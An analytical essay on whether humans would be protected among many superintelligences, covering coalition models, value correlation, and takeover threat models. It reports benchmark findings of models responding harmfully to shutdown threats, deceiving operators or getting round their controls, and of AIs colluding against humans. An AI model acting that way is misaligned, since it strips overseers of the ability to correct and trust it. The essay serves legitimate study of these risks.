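# Would humans be protected in a world of many superintelligences?

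## The argument that many superintelligences would be safer for humans

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task, including planning and strategy. Definitions vary a little. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, uses the term for any AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The definition here includes strategy because much of the debate depends on who would win a negotiation or a war.

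Much of the writing on the dangers of superintelligence imagines one system that overtakes every rival and then controls the world. This is a unipolar world, in which one superintelligence, or one group acting with a single goal, holds decisive power. In a multipolar world, several superintelligences with different goals hold power and none can dictate to the rest. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralized AI, describes these as the ends of a spectrum and places a world with a few national AI projects somewhere in the middle.

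It also matters whom a superintelligence cares about. A friendly one values the welfare of humans in general for its own sake, whether a little or a lot. An unfriendly one gives human welfare no weight, or too little to affect what it does, though it need not hate anybody. A loyal one serves a particular person, company or state. Loyalty is easy to mistake for friendliness because the two look much the same to the owner, but a loyal superintelligence may be as dangerous to everyone else as an unfriendly one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that loyal systems are to be expected because states will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and states that do not put power first will probably lose influence to those that do.

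### The argument in steps

The hope that humans would be safer with many superintelligences borrows from politics. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* is an early statement of it. According to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post written mostly in reply to the book, the idea is that a variety of AIs would let people reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that matches humans in general ability.) One version, described next, relies on friendly AIs to provide the checks.

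1. Many superintelligences will exist at once, and none will be able to dictate to the rest.
2. Some of them will be friendly.
3. The friendly ones will want to secure a place for humans.
4. They will be able to secure it, whatever the others want.
5. So humans' interests will be protected.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. Humans would not be protected if the friendly superintelligences lost every dispute, or if the capable, well-placed ones cared only about their owners.

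### One friendly AI in ten

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, illustrates the argument with numbers. It supposes that each new AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's, which is close to what "friendly" means here. It also assumes that the AIs seek power and can improve themselves, so the survivors will eventually become superintelligent. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population survives instead, the friendly share will probably be close to ten percent, by the law of large numbers, so humans can be nearly sure of having some advocates.

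The two philosophers prefer a world of many superintelligences. They argue that a critical mass of friendly AIs might be enough to keep humans safe, even when most AIs are not friendly. Humans might also keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do in multilateral alliances.

Friendly AIs' expected share of power is the same in both cases, so a large population is not clearly better for humans. Let *s* be the friendly share and *f(s)* be how well humans fare at that share, with *f(0)* = 0 and *f(1)* = 1. A single ruler with a 0.1 chance of being friendly has an expected value of 0.1 × *f(1)* + 0.9 × *f(0)*, or 0.1. A large population has a value of *f(0.1)*. If human welfare rises in proportion to the friendly share, *f(0.1)* is also 0.1, and having many AIs makes the outcome more certain but no better on average. The large population is better on average only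 if a small friendly share gives humans a disproportionately large benefit. It is worse if friendly AIs achieve nothing until they hold a majority.

Suppose there are nine superintelligences of equal power, each with an independent ten percent chance of being friendly. The chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 percent, and the chance that five or more are friendly is about 0.09 percent. Compared with a single ruler that has the same ten percent chance of being friendly, humans are about six times more likely to be protected if one friendly superintelligence is enough, but more than a hundred times less likely if a majority is needed. Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how superintelligences would settle their disagreements.

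The argument also depends on the AIs being independent. If every developer uses much the same training method and that method has a flaw, nine AIs are closer to one random draw than to nine. In the extreme case, either all of them are friendly or none is, and humans have the same ten percent chance they had with a single ruler.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that many superintelligences might fight long, fruitless wars, and that humans could then become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the combatants wished them well. They accept that if persistent conflict is likely enough, taking the one-time risk of a single ruler would be safer. They tentatively favour a multipolar world, and tell readers who disagree to reverse the direction of every recommendation in the draft.

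### Where the objections fall

There may not be many superintelligences for long. The first to gain a large lead could disable the others before they can defend themselves, and most of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft models how the outcome would depend on lag, attack and defence times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence, raise a different possibility in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the book's online supplement. Several AIs might jointly build one successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid the losses from competing. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict how many AIs there would be. Bayesian Investor takes up an older worry of Yudkowsky's, that even without merging, a group of equal AIs could keep one another in check and still act as a single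 unchecked government over humans.

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) defends the premise that there will be many superintelligences. Wu argues that a leader takes time to turn a breakthrough into power, and that its rivals need only enough of the same technology to resist, which usually takes less time than it takes to dominate. Wu's example is the atomic bomb. Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first bomb exploded in 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. This is fair evidence about human states but weaker evidence about superintelligences, which might pass from discovery to weapon much faster and might not share whatever held the United States back.

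Yudkowsky and Soares mainly object to the premise that some superintelligences will be friendly. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, another page of the supplement, they come close to granting the logic of the ten percent case. They say that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, then perhaps they could build a great many and get "a tenth of the universe" once the good ones struck a deal. But they deny that anyone can make one in ten good. Developers grow modern AIs by training rather than designing them piece by piece, and Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity is nowhere near able to hit so narrow a target ten percent of the time, so a thousand AIs with a thousand slightly different strange goals would include no advocate for humans. The dispute is therefore largely about what fraction of superintelligences would be friendly. Someone who thinks friendliness is fairly easy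 to produce can accept nearly everything else on that page and still be hopeful.

The premise that friendly superintelligences will want to secure a place for humans is nearly true by definition if they are fully friendly, but it may fail if they are only partly friendly, or friendly in a distorted way. Wu's example is an AI that people ask to make them happy, and that keeps them content with drugs. Wu thinks a multipolar world copes better with this sort of mistake, because other AIs can punish or correct one that goes to extremes, whereas nobody can correct a sole ruler. That works only if the other AIs notice the mistake and care about it. The premise may also fail for a superintelligence loyal to one government. It may protect only that government's citizens, so counting it as "pro-human" would overstate how many AIs would protect humans in general.

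Many people who accept all of this still doubt that friendly superintelligences would be able to protect humans. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that they might not, because attacking may be much easier than defending. For example, one hostile AI could release an engineered virus, and even if friendly AIs helped develop a vaccine, it would still have to go through clinical trials and mass production. They also expect AIs to collude against humans wherever collusion serves the goals of each. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) proves results only for one AI and one human decision-maker. For several AIs, it conjectures that peace probably requires every advanced AI to lack an incentive for confrontation, so a single exception is enough to bring some conflict. If that is right,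 adding more AIs makes conflict more likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have an objection that involves no fighting. Two superintelligences can agree to respect each other's property without agreeing to respect anyone else's. Humans have little leverage to insist on being included, because there is little they could withhold from the AIs or do to them. A friendly AI taking part in the negotiations could insist on their behalf. Whether it would succeed depends on how much it holds and what it is prepared to give up.

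Some arguments for the same conclusion don't require any friendly AIs. Wu suggests that the efforts of different AIs may cancel out, and that one AI might block another's attempt to exterminate humans because the extermination would strengthen a rival. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a superintelligence too strong for anyone to punish would still treat humans better if it had to compete with others for what humans produce. On this account, a superintelligence could be both powerful and misaligned without dooming humans. The standard reply is that strong agents need not treat weak ones well when they gain nothing by it, as people's treatment of ants suggests. These arguments also bear on the friendly-minority argument, because a friendly minority too weak to protect humans alone might manage it if some of the unfriendly majority had their own reasons not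 to object.

### The case against a single ruler

Several defenders of plurality focus more on showing that a single AI would be dangerous than on showing that many would be safe. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists many such dangers, including that a central authority could lock in its own values permanently, that a single project gives attackers a single target, and that rival powers might start a war to prevent a takeover they only suspect. The post also lists risks of a multipolar world, including the spread of bioweapons and constant takeover attempts, and concludes only that multipolar worlds deserve more study.

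In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" future, where safety comes from the flawless design of one AI, with a "Plural" one, where it comes from checks and balances among many. Naam argues that plural societies have historically been more resilient and have done more for the freedom and well-being of their people, so anyone who says AI is different bears the burden of proof. In a later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam calls concentration of power the greatest risk.

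Naam's plural world differs somewhat from the one in the numbered argument, because almost everyone in it has access to powerful AI and is protected by a multitude of AIs that do what their users want. In the terms used here, those AIs are loyal, and billions of AIs, each loyal to its own user, might together amount to something like friendliness. But this assumes that the AIs will keep serving their users after becoming far more capable than them, which Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute, as would Bengio and colleagues. The record of plural human societies can't settle whether they would, because humans held the power on every side.

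A world of many superintelligences could be safer for humans than a world ruled by one and still be dangerous.

### What "protected" can mean

People who disagree about whether humans would be protected sometimes have different outcomes in mind. The weakest is that humans do not die out. A stronger one is that humans end up no worse off than they were before advanced AI. The strongest is that what happens to humans, and to the world after them, still depends partly on what they choose.

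These do not always occur together. In Wu's worst scenario, the AIs still find humans useful and keep them as slaves, at least for a while, so humans survive far below the baseline. In the best scenario, the AIs act as "very kind gods" and civilization flourishes beyond anything in history. Humans are then well above the baseline, but they may have no more control over events than people ordinarily have over gods. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out the ten percent case, they refer to humanity's chance of surviving, but a few lines later they say humanity is less likely to lose its power. The second is a different claim, and it is harder to support with a minority of one in ten.

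*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report on how AIs might take power from people, is concerned with protection in the strongest sense. Carlsmith considers the number of AIs in charge secondary, because humans can lose all their power to many competing systems just as they can to one. Chimpanzees are powerless today even though no single person or institution rules the world. He accepts that humans in a multipolar world might reach a compromise and share power with AIs they could not correct. But he expects the situation to be dire by the time anyone needs such a compromise, and he doubts that it would last, since AIs with long-term goals would still have reasons to gather more power. He thinks sharing power with AIs may turn out to be the right course, provided that people choose it deliberately instead of having it forced on them.

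How much a friendly minority has to achieve depends on which sense of "protected" one picks. Keeping people alive, or as prosperous as they were, takes a roughly fixed amount of resources, which becomes a smaller part of the total as the AIs' economy grows. A minority with a small share of the resources might well be able to provide that, as long as nobody attacks. Giving people a say over the future requires a share of power that keeps pace with everyone else's. In the notation of the ten percent case, *f* may rise steeply from zero if the goal is survival and much more slowly if the goal is a say, so a one-in-ten minority could be ample for survival but close to useless for securing a say.

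## How likely it is that some superintelligences would be friendly

Nobody has measured the chance that a superintelligence would be friendly, and the ten percent that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use is only an example. Even if we knew the chance for one AI, we couldn't use it alone to work out how likely a group is to include a friendly one, because whether each AI is friendly may be correlated with whether the others are.

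### Eleven AIs with a ten percent chance each

Suppose there are eleven superintelligences and each has a 10 percent chance of being friendly. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69 percent. If either all eleven are friendly or none are, the chance is only 10 percent.

A beta-binomial distribution can model cases between full independence and perfect correlation. It assumes that the developers' common methods have an unknown success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and that each AI independently turns out friendly with that probability. With the parameters 0.1 and 0.9, the average rate is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), which is still ten percent, and the correlation between any two AIs is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 + 1), which is one half. The rate is usually close to zero and occasionally close to one.

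The chance that the first of the eleven AIs is unfriendly is 0.9. If it is unfriendly, that is evidence against the methods the AIs share, so the chance that the second is also unfriendly rises to 1.9/2, or 0.95. After two unfriendly AIs the chance for the next is 2.9/3, and after ten it is 10.9/11. The chance that all eleven are unfriendly is the product of these eleven fractions, 0.73, which leaves a chance of about 27 percent that at least one is friendly. Three AIs would give the same chance if each independently had a 0.9 chance of being unfriendly.

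Building more AIs does little to make up for the correlation:

| Chance of at least one friendly AI | Independent | Correlation of one half | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 AIs | 69% | 27% | 10% |
| 100 AIs | over 99.9% | 41% | 10% |
| 1,000 AIs | over 99.9% | 53% | 10% |

The law of large numbers no longer guarantees that about a tenth of the superintelligences will be friendly either. With a correlation of one half, the friendly share of a very large population approaches the common success rate, and there is a 62 percent chance that that rate is below one in a hundred.

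Correlation is bad for humans if one friendly AI is enough to protect them. It is good for them if a single hostile AI could kill everyone, as Bengio and colleagues fear, because then humans need all eleven to be friendly. The chance of that is one in ten if the AIs share one fate and one in a hundred billion if they are independent. (Correlation also helps if the friendly AIs need a majority.)

How much this matters depends on how likely each AI is to be friendly. If each had a fifty percent chance, eleven AIs with a correlation of one half would include at least one friendly AI about 83 percent of the time. If the chance were one in a million, which is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, even eleven independent AIs would almost certainly include none.

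### Why the AIs might succeed or fail together

The number of superintelligences is a poor measure of how many independent chances there are that one will be friendly. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, all starting with the same values. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so eleven superintelligences might come from three or four developers.

Those developers also work in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on whether AI models' legal judgments match people's, gives several reasons why models from different companies resemble one another. The models learn from overlapping collections of web text, share a basic architecture, and begin by learning to predict the next word. Their developers then adjust them with similar methods. The paper argues that people's judgments vary more because their lives and cultures differ and no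 common training objective makes their judgments more alike.

### How alike current models are

The evidence comes from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some of it concerns their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* voters with an average correlation of *φ* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent voters, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If friendliness correlated as strongly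 as these errors did, the chance of at least one friendly AI among eleven would be about 32 percent.

The correlation seems to grow with ability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. This agreement was more common among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this trend continued up to superintelligence, the independent case would be the least realistic of the three.

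*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern but a more hopeful result. When several of its fifteen models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote of all fifteen (84.3 percent correct) did worse than the best single model (90.5 percent). Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. So a group whose errors are correlated can still nearly always include one member that is right, provided the members are good to begin with, which AIs with a ten percent chance of success are not.

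A model may misread a legal question for reasons unrelated to its values, so studies of values are more relevant. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 106 models on 625 scenarios, with 150,000 queries to each model, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international poll. The more advanced models clustered tightly, outside the human range. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any single country did.

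*AI Worldviews*, by the investor Tunguz, describes an exercise that used the same survey but got a different result. *The Economist* gave the survey to 25 models and found that their answers differed widely, and that the company a model came from was a weak guide to its answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered much like R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while R1 had little in common with a later DeepSeek model. The two findings are partly compatible, because models' answers can be close together compared with the full range of human answers and still vary considerably.

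Tests of models' behaviour give similar results to the survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models from ten families 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, and judged what the models did rather than what they said. On a scale of moral values, care or loyalty ranked first for 11 of the 14 models. On a scale of everyday values, privacy ranked in the bottom two for every model.

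In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, and inferred from their choices how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models had more similar preferences, but shared preferences need not be friendly ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model can hold preferences like these while describing itself as impartial. A superintelligence that kept them would be much friendlier to some humans than to others.

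The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the same method to newer models, asking them which of two people, companies or countries they trust more or would rather see gain influence. According to *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), the dashboard shows that models rank these almost identically. In a simpler test, Parikh gave 105 models from more than twenty laboratories 96 prompts, eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. When told to "Name a tree", the models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which he had human data.

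Naming a tree is not a moral choice, but the result is hard to dismiss. Some earlier research, which compared longer texts, was easier to doubt. It found that different models wrote strikingly similar things, an effect the researchers called the "Artificial Hivemind". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the software used to measure similarity gives high scores to any two answers to the same prompt. Answers containing quite different ideas scored 0.70 to 0.72, not far below the 0.8 that the earlier work had treated as a sign of convergence. The critique concludes that the effect is real but smaller than it had seemed. Parikh's method avoids this problem because it only checks whether one-word answers match.

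To make AIs more independent, developers would need to know why the AIs are alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the cause is the web text that models learn from first. Parikh studied three open model families whose developers had released intermediate versions, and found that the largest shift towards the common answers came later, when developers trained the models on examples of good replies. A company can choose different examples much more easily than it can do without most of what people have written.

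### Where current models differ

Companies want different things from their models. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document called a constitution, and OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec. Such documents leave a lot open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 questions that force a choice between two worthwhile values, and put them to twelve models from four companies. The models diverged strongly on more than 70,000 of them. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini tended to favour emotional depth and the models from OpenAI and xAI efficiency. Anthropic and OpenAI have both issued new versions of their documents since, so the pattern may have changed.

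*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* used the same data to rank each model's values and found that Claude's ranking was negatively correlated with that of xAI's Grok. This is limited evidence against a shared fate, because Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had picked the 43,960 questions behind the rankings for the disagreement they produced between models, which explains some of the negative correlation. Models may well agree on most questions and disagree only on the difficult ones. The friendly-minority argument also depends mainly on whether an AI gives any weight to human welfare, and a disagreement over emotional depth and efficiency has little bearing on that.

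Rates of misconduct vary widely between models. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed ten models in 35 simulated office jobs, 25 times each. During routine work, the model came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and a chance to respond harmfully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 0.2 percent of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.1 percent. Successive models from the same company also differed a great deal. The rate was 7.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.6, and it fell from 12.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 4.2 percent for GPT-5.5.

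This is the best evidence here against the view that either all superintelligences would be friendly or none would. Companies with much the same data and architecture got very different results, so a model's conduct must depend partly on choices that each company makes for itself. But the evidence comes from simulated offices and from models far weaker than a superintelligence. A method that works on today's models could stop working on all of them at the same stage, and the present differences would then matter little.

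It is also unclear whether friendliness is a single trait that an AI either has or lacks. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios where good behaviour has a downside. It found that models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others, and that a general factor explained much of the variation. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared models' scores across a range of alignment tests and found an average correlation of only 0.107, slightly above chance. If the second result is closer to the truth, an AI could be honest and obedient and still care very little about people in general.

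### Loyal AIs and the people who own none

A developer that learned to control its AIs perfectly could make them serve anyone it chose. Few customers would pay for an AI that gave strangers' interests the same weight as the customer's, so most of the resulting superintelligences could be loyal to particular people, with hardly any friendly to humans in general.

Present tests do not distinguish a friendly AI from a loyal one very well. Most of the misconduct in AM-Bench is directed at the people who run the model, such as deceiving them or getting round their controls, so a perfectly loyal AI would score as well as a friendly one. Owners can also steer a model towards their own purposes after its developer has finished with it. Dong and colleagues tested several models and found that an AI's priorities shifted with the software through which it acted, and shifted more when someone added written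 instructions designed to steer them.

Counting AIs that are loyal to an owner as friendly to humans in general can greatly overstate the chance of having a friendly one. Suppose ten percent of superintelligences do what their makers intended, but nine in ten of these are loyal to an owner. Then only one percent are friendly to humans in general. Among eleven independent AIs, the chance that at least one is friendly is 69 percent if the loyal ones are counted and about 10 percent if they are not.

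If five governments and six companies each had a loyal superintelligence, a farmer in a country without one would have nobody acting for her, though the eleven owners might keep one another in check quite effectively. Even if none of the AIs wished her harm, one whose owner wanted the water she depends on would work out how to get it, and the others would object only if their own owners stood to lose. In the past, people in her position could have some influence because rulers needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An owner whose AI can do the work and the fighting needs them much less.

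She still has some hope, because the owners are people (or are run by people), and many people care somewhat about strangers. A loyal AI would carry out its owner's generous wishes as well as the selfish ones. The owners' values might also be more independent of one another than those produced by training, because people's values varied much more widely in the comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. But a few heads of government and company directors are not a random sample of humanity. Their goodwill could also end with an election, a coup or a change of mind, and the AI would then be just as loyal to whoever came next.

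Naam proposes giving almost everyone a powerful AI. That would help the farmer only if her AI could compete with those of governments and large companies. If the strongest models stay with the few who can afford to train and run them, she might own an AI and still be little better off.

### Whether making more AIs would help

Adding another superintelligence cannot lower the chance that at least one is friendly, unless making it changes the others. In practice it probably would. The most likely way to get many superintelligences is a race, which gives each developer less time to find out whether its methods work. A race with more developers would also have more careless ones.

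Making more AIs can compensate for making each one less carefully, but how much depends on how correlated their outcomes are. Suppose a single AI, made slowly, has a ten percent chance of being friendly, and the alternative is eleven made in a hurry. If the eleven are independent, each one's chance can fall to just under one percent before the group becomes less likely than the single AI to include a friendly one. With a correlation of one half, the limit is about 3.5 percent. If either all or none of them would be friendly, any loss of care makes a friendly AI less likely.

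Those limits favor the eleven-AI case, because they count one friendly AI among ten unfriendly ones as equal to a friendly AI that rules alone. With ten unfriendly AIs around, any of them might be able to do lasting damage before the friendly one could respond. The friendly AI would also have to stay friendly, which competing with the others might make harder.

Adding an AI built differently can raise the chance that at least one is friendly more than adding another of the same kind. If ten AIs each have a ten percent chance of being friendly, with a correlation of one half, the chance that at least one is friendly is 26.0 percent. An eleventh of the same kind raises it to 26.7 percent, whereas an independent eleventh with the same ten percent chance would raise it to 33.4 percent. Unfamiliar methods might well be less reliable, but even an independent AI with a one percent chance of being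 friendly would add slightly more than another AI built like the rest.

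## How superintelligences with different goals would decide, and when the friendly ones lose

Even without a vote, unfriendly superintelligences might overrule friendly ones through greater numbers, resources or force, and a friendly minority's chances differ in each case. A minority that is powerless under majority rule might be able to protect every human if each AI had a veto.

Suppose again that there are eleven superintelligences, each with an independent ten percent chance of being friendly. They disagree about whether to take the land and energy that humans live on. For now, suppose also that every unfriendly one wants to.

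### One AI, one vote

If each AI has one vote and the majority decides, humans need at least six of the eleven AIs to be friendly. The chance of exactly *k* friendly ones is C(11, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* AIs out of eleven. Summing this from *k* = 6 to 11 gives about 0.03 percent, or one in 3,400. A single ruler with a ten percent chance of being friendly is more than 300 times as likely to be friendly as the majority is.

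The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the theorem that explains this in 1785. It concerns a group, such as a jury, that chooses between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem assumes each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For superintelligences, a "right" vote is a vote to protect humans, and the chance of casting one is the chance of being friendly.

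Below one half the theorem works in reverse. A voter with a 40 percent chance of being right has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, so a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer:

| Chance that each AI is friendly | 1 AI | 3 AIs | 11 AIs | 101 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% | practically zero |

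If about a tenth of AIs are friendly to humans and decisions are made by majority vote, the law of large numbers makes it almost certain that a large enough group will include some advocates for humans, and that they will be outvoted.

*Jury theorems*, another survey of the field, calls the independence assumption highly problematic even for voters who never communicate, and AIs trained on the same text by the same methods are unlikely to satisfy it. With a correlation of one half between any two AIs, the chance of a friendly majority among eleven rises to about 8 percent. If either all eleven are friendly or none are, the chance is 10 percent. Correlation therefore improves humans' odds under majority rule, but only to roughly what they were with a single ruler.

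The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the unfriendly AIs may hardly care about the vote if the land at stake is a tiny part of what they own. If each of them voted by coin toss, humans would win 62 percent of the time with one friendly AI and 75 percent of the time with two. Real votes would be less random, since a little extra land is still better than none, but an AI with so little at stake might change its vote for a small favour.

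Superintelligences would have little reason to give each AI an equal vote. An AI can copy itself, so equal votes would give control to whichever AI copied itself fastest. An AI that owned half the world's factories would probably not accept the same voting power as one that owned a single data centre.

### Resources, vetoes and separate shares

Voting in proportion to resources is more plausible, because it roughly tracks who would win a fight. If one AI holds more than half of the resources, it decides everything, and humans have the same ten percent chance as with a single ruler. Suppose three AIs hold 30 percent each and the other eight share the remaining 10 percent. Any two of the large AIs have a majority, while one large AI and all eight small ones have only 40 percent, so the small ones never affect the result. Humans then need at least two of the three large AIs to be friendly, and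 the chance of that is 2.8 percent.

If each AI has a veto, how well humans are protected depends on the disagreement point, meaning what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. If humans keep their land until all eleven AIs agree to take it, a single friendly AI can block the plan, and the chance of having at least one is 69 percent. But if each AI may do as it likes until all eleven agree on a rule, a single unfriendly AI can veto the rule that would protect humans, so they are safe only if all eleven are friendly. Russia used a veto in this second way in February 2022, when, as one of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council with that power, it blocked a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine.

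The eleven might also divide the world and let each AI rule its own share. A friendly AI could then look after the people in its territory without the others' permission. If each share held the same number of people and nobody could move, a tenth of humanity would live under a friendly ruler on average, and 31 percent of the time nobody would. If people could move freely, the friendly AI had room for them, and the other AIs respected the borders, everyone would be safe 69 percent of the time. But a virus or a badly overheated atmosphere would cross the borders even if every AI kept to the agreement.

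The following table gives the chance of having enough friendly AIs under each of these rules.

| Rule | Friendly AIs needed | Independent | Correlation of one half | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, one vote | 6 of 11 | 0.03% | 8% | 10% |
| Votes by resources, three large AIs | 2 of the 3 large ones | 2.8% | 9% | 10% |
| Veto, humans safe by default | 1 of 11 | 69% | 27% | 10% |
| Veto, humans unsafe by default | 11 of 11 | one in 100 billion | 1.2% | 10% |
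| Separate shares, humans free to move | 1 of 11 | 69% | 27% | 10% |

### Rule by the strongest coalition

Votes, vetoes and borders matter only if something makes the losers comply, and superintelligences might have no authority above them to enforce the rules. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied groups without such an authority in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008). In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows. Any coalition with more than half of the total power can remove everyone outside it. The survivors may then do the same to one another, and nobody can make a binding promise not to.

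Members care first about surviving and then about their share of the spoils. In the simplest version, a member with power *γ* in a ruling coalition with total power *Γ* receives a share of *γ*/*Γ*. Each member therefore prefers the least powerful coalition that includes it and will not later remove it. The results depend heavily on these assumed preferences, which rule out keeping a partner out of kindness.

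Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two have more than half of the total of 12, so they could remove the third. But once two were left, the stronger would have more than half of the remaining power and would remove the weaker. The weaker member of each pair can foresee this and refuses to join, so all three survive. The coalition of three is stable because every smaller coalition that could overthrow it is unstable.

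If an AI with a power of 10 is added, it is the strongest of the four but holds less than half of the total power of 22. It would then remove any AI that had helped it win. The three weaker AIs have a combined power of 12 and already know that they can live together, so they unite and remove it.

Suppose that humans, with a power of 0.1, join the original three AIs. The AIs can remove them at no risk, since the coalition that remains is stable, and each AI gains a little. For example, the share of the AI with a power of 5 rises from 41.3 to 41.7 percent. In the model, any gain is enough for the AIs to remove the humans.

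Weak parties do survive in one case. If there are only two AIs, with powers of 4 and 3.95, and humans again have 0.1, neither AI has more than half of the total. Either AI could defeat the other with human help, but the humans won't help because they would be the winner's next victims. The weaker AI won't join the stronger one against the humans because it would be the next victim. All three therefore survive, but only while the gap between the two AIs is smaller than the humans' power. A modest advance by either AI would end this protection.

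In the model, when members of a group are nearly equal in power, only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. Out of eleven nearly equal superintelligences, the seven weakest would remove the four strongest. This lowers the chance that at least one friendly superintelligence remains from 69 percent to 52 percent. A friendly AI can't make itself safe just by growing stronger, because being among the strongest may lead the others to unite against it.

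The struggle to succeed Lenin partly fits the model. Zinoviev, Kamenev and Stalin joined forces against Trotsky, who had led the Red Army, and Trotsky lost the post of war commissar in January 1925. Their alliance then broke up, whereas the AIs with power 3, 4 and 5 coexist in the model. Stalin allied with Bukharin to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by the end of 1929 he had pushed Bukharin out of the Politburo too. The model assumes that power stays fixed, but Stalin's grew throughout the struggle. The power of superintelligences that can improve themselves would probably change even faster.

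The assumption about small coalitions does not fit a friendly AI, which would rather rule with humans than without them. Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and the one with 3 is friendly. The AI with 4 would not risk ruling with only the AI with 5, so it needs the friendly AI, which can refuse to stay unless humans are kept. An AI with a quarter of the power might then save humans that the other two would have removed. But it has this influence only because the other two can't trust each other. If they could commit to sharing power permanently, they could drop both the friendly AI and the humans.

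### How superintelligences might agree without humans

Much of the pessimism about multipolar worlds comes from the idea that superintelligences could bind themselves in ways that people can't. In the mailing list message *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that the people running the larger firm serve its owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to two AIs, which could create a third to act for both.

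The merged AI would pursue a weighted sum of the original AIs' goals, with larger weights for the AIs that brought more power. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai expects AIs to cooperate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, and concludes that they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

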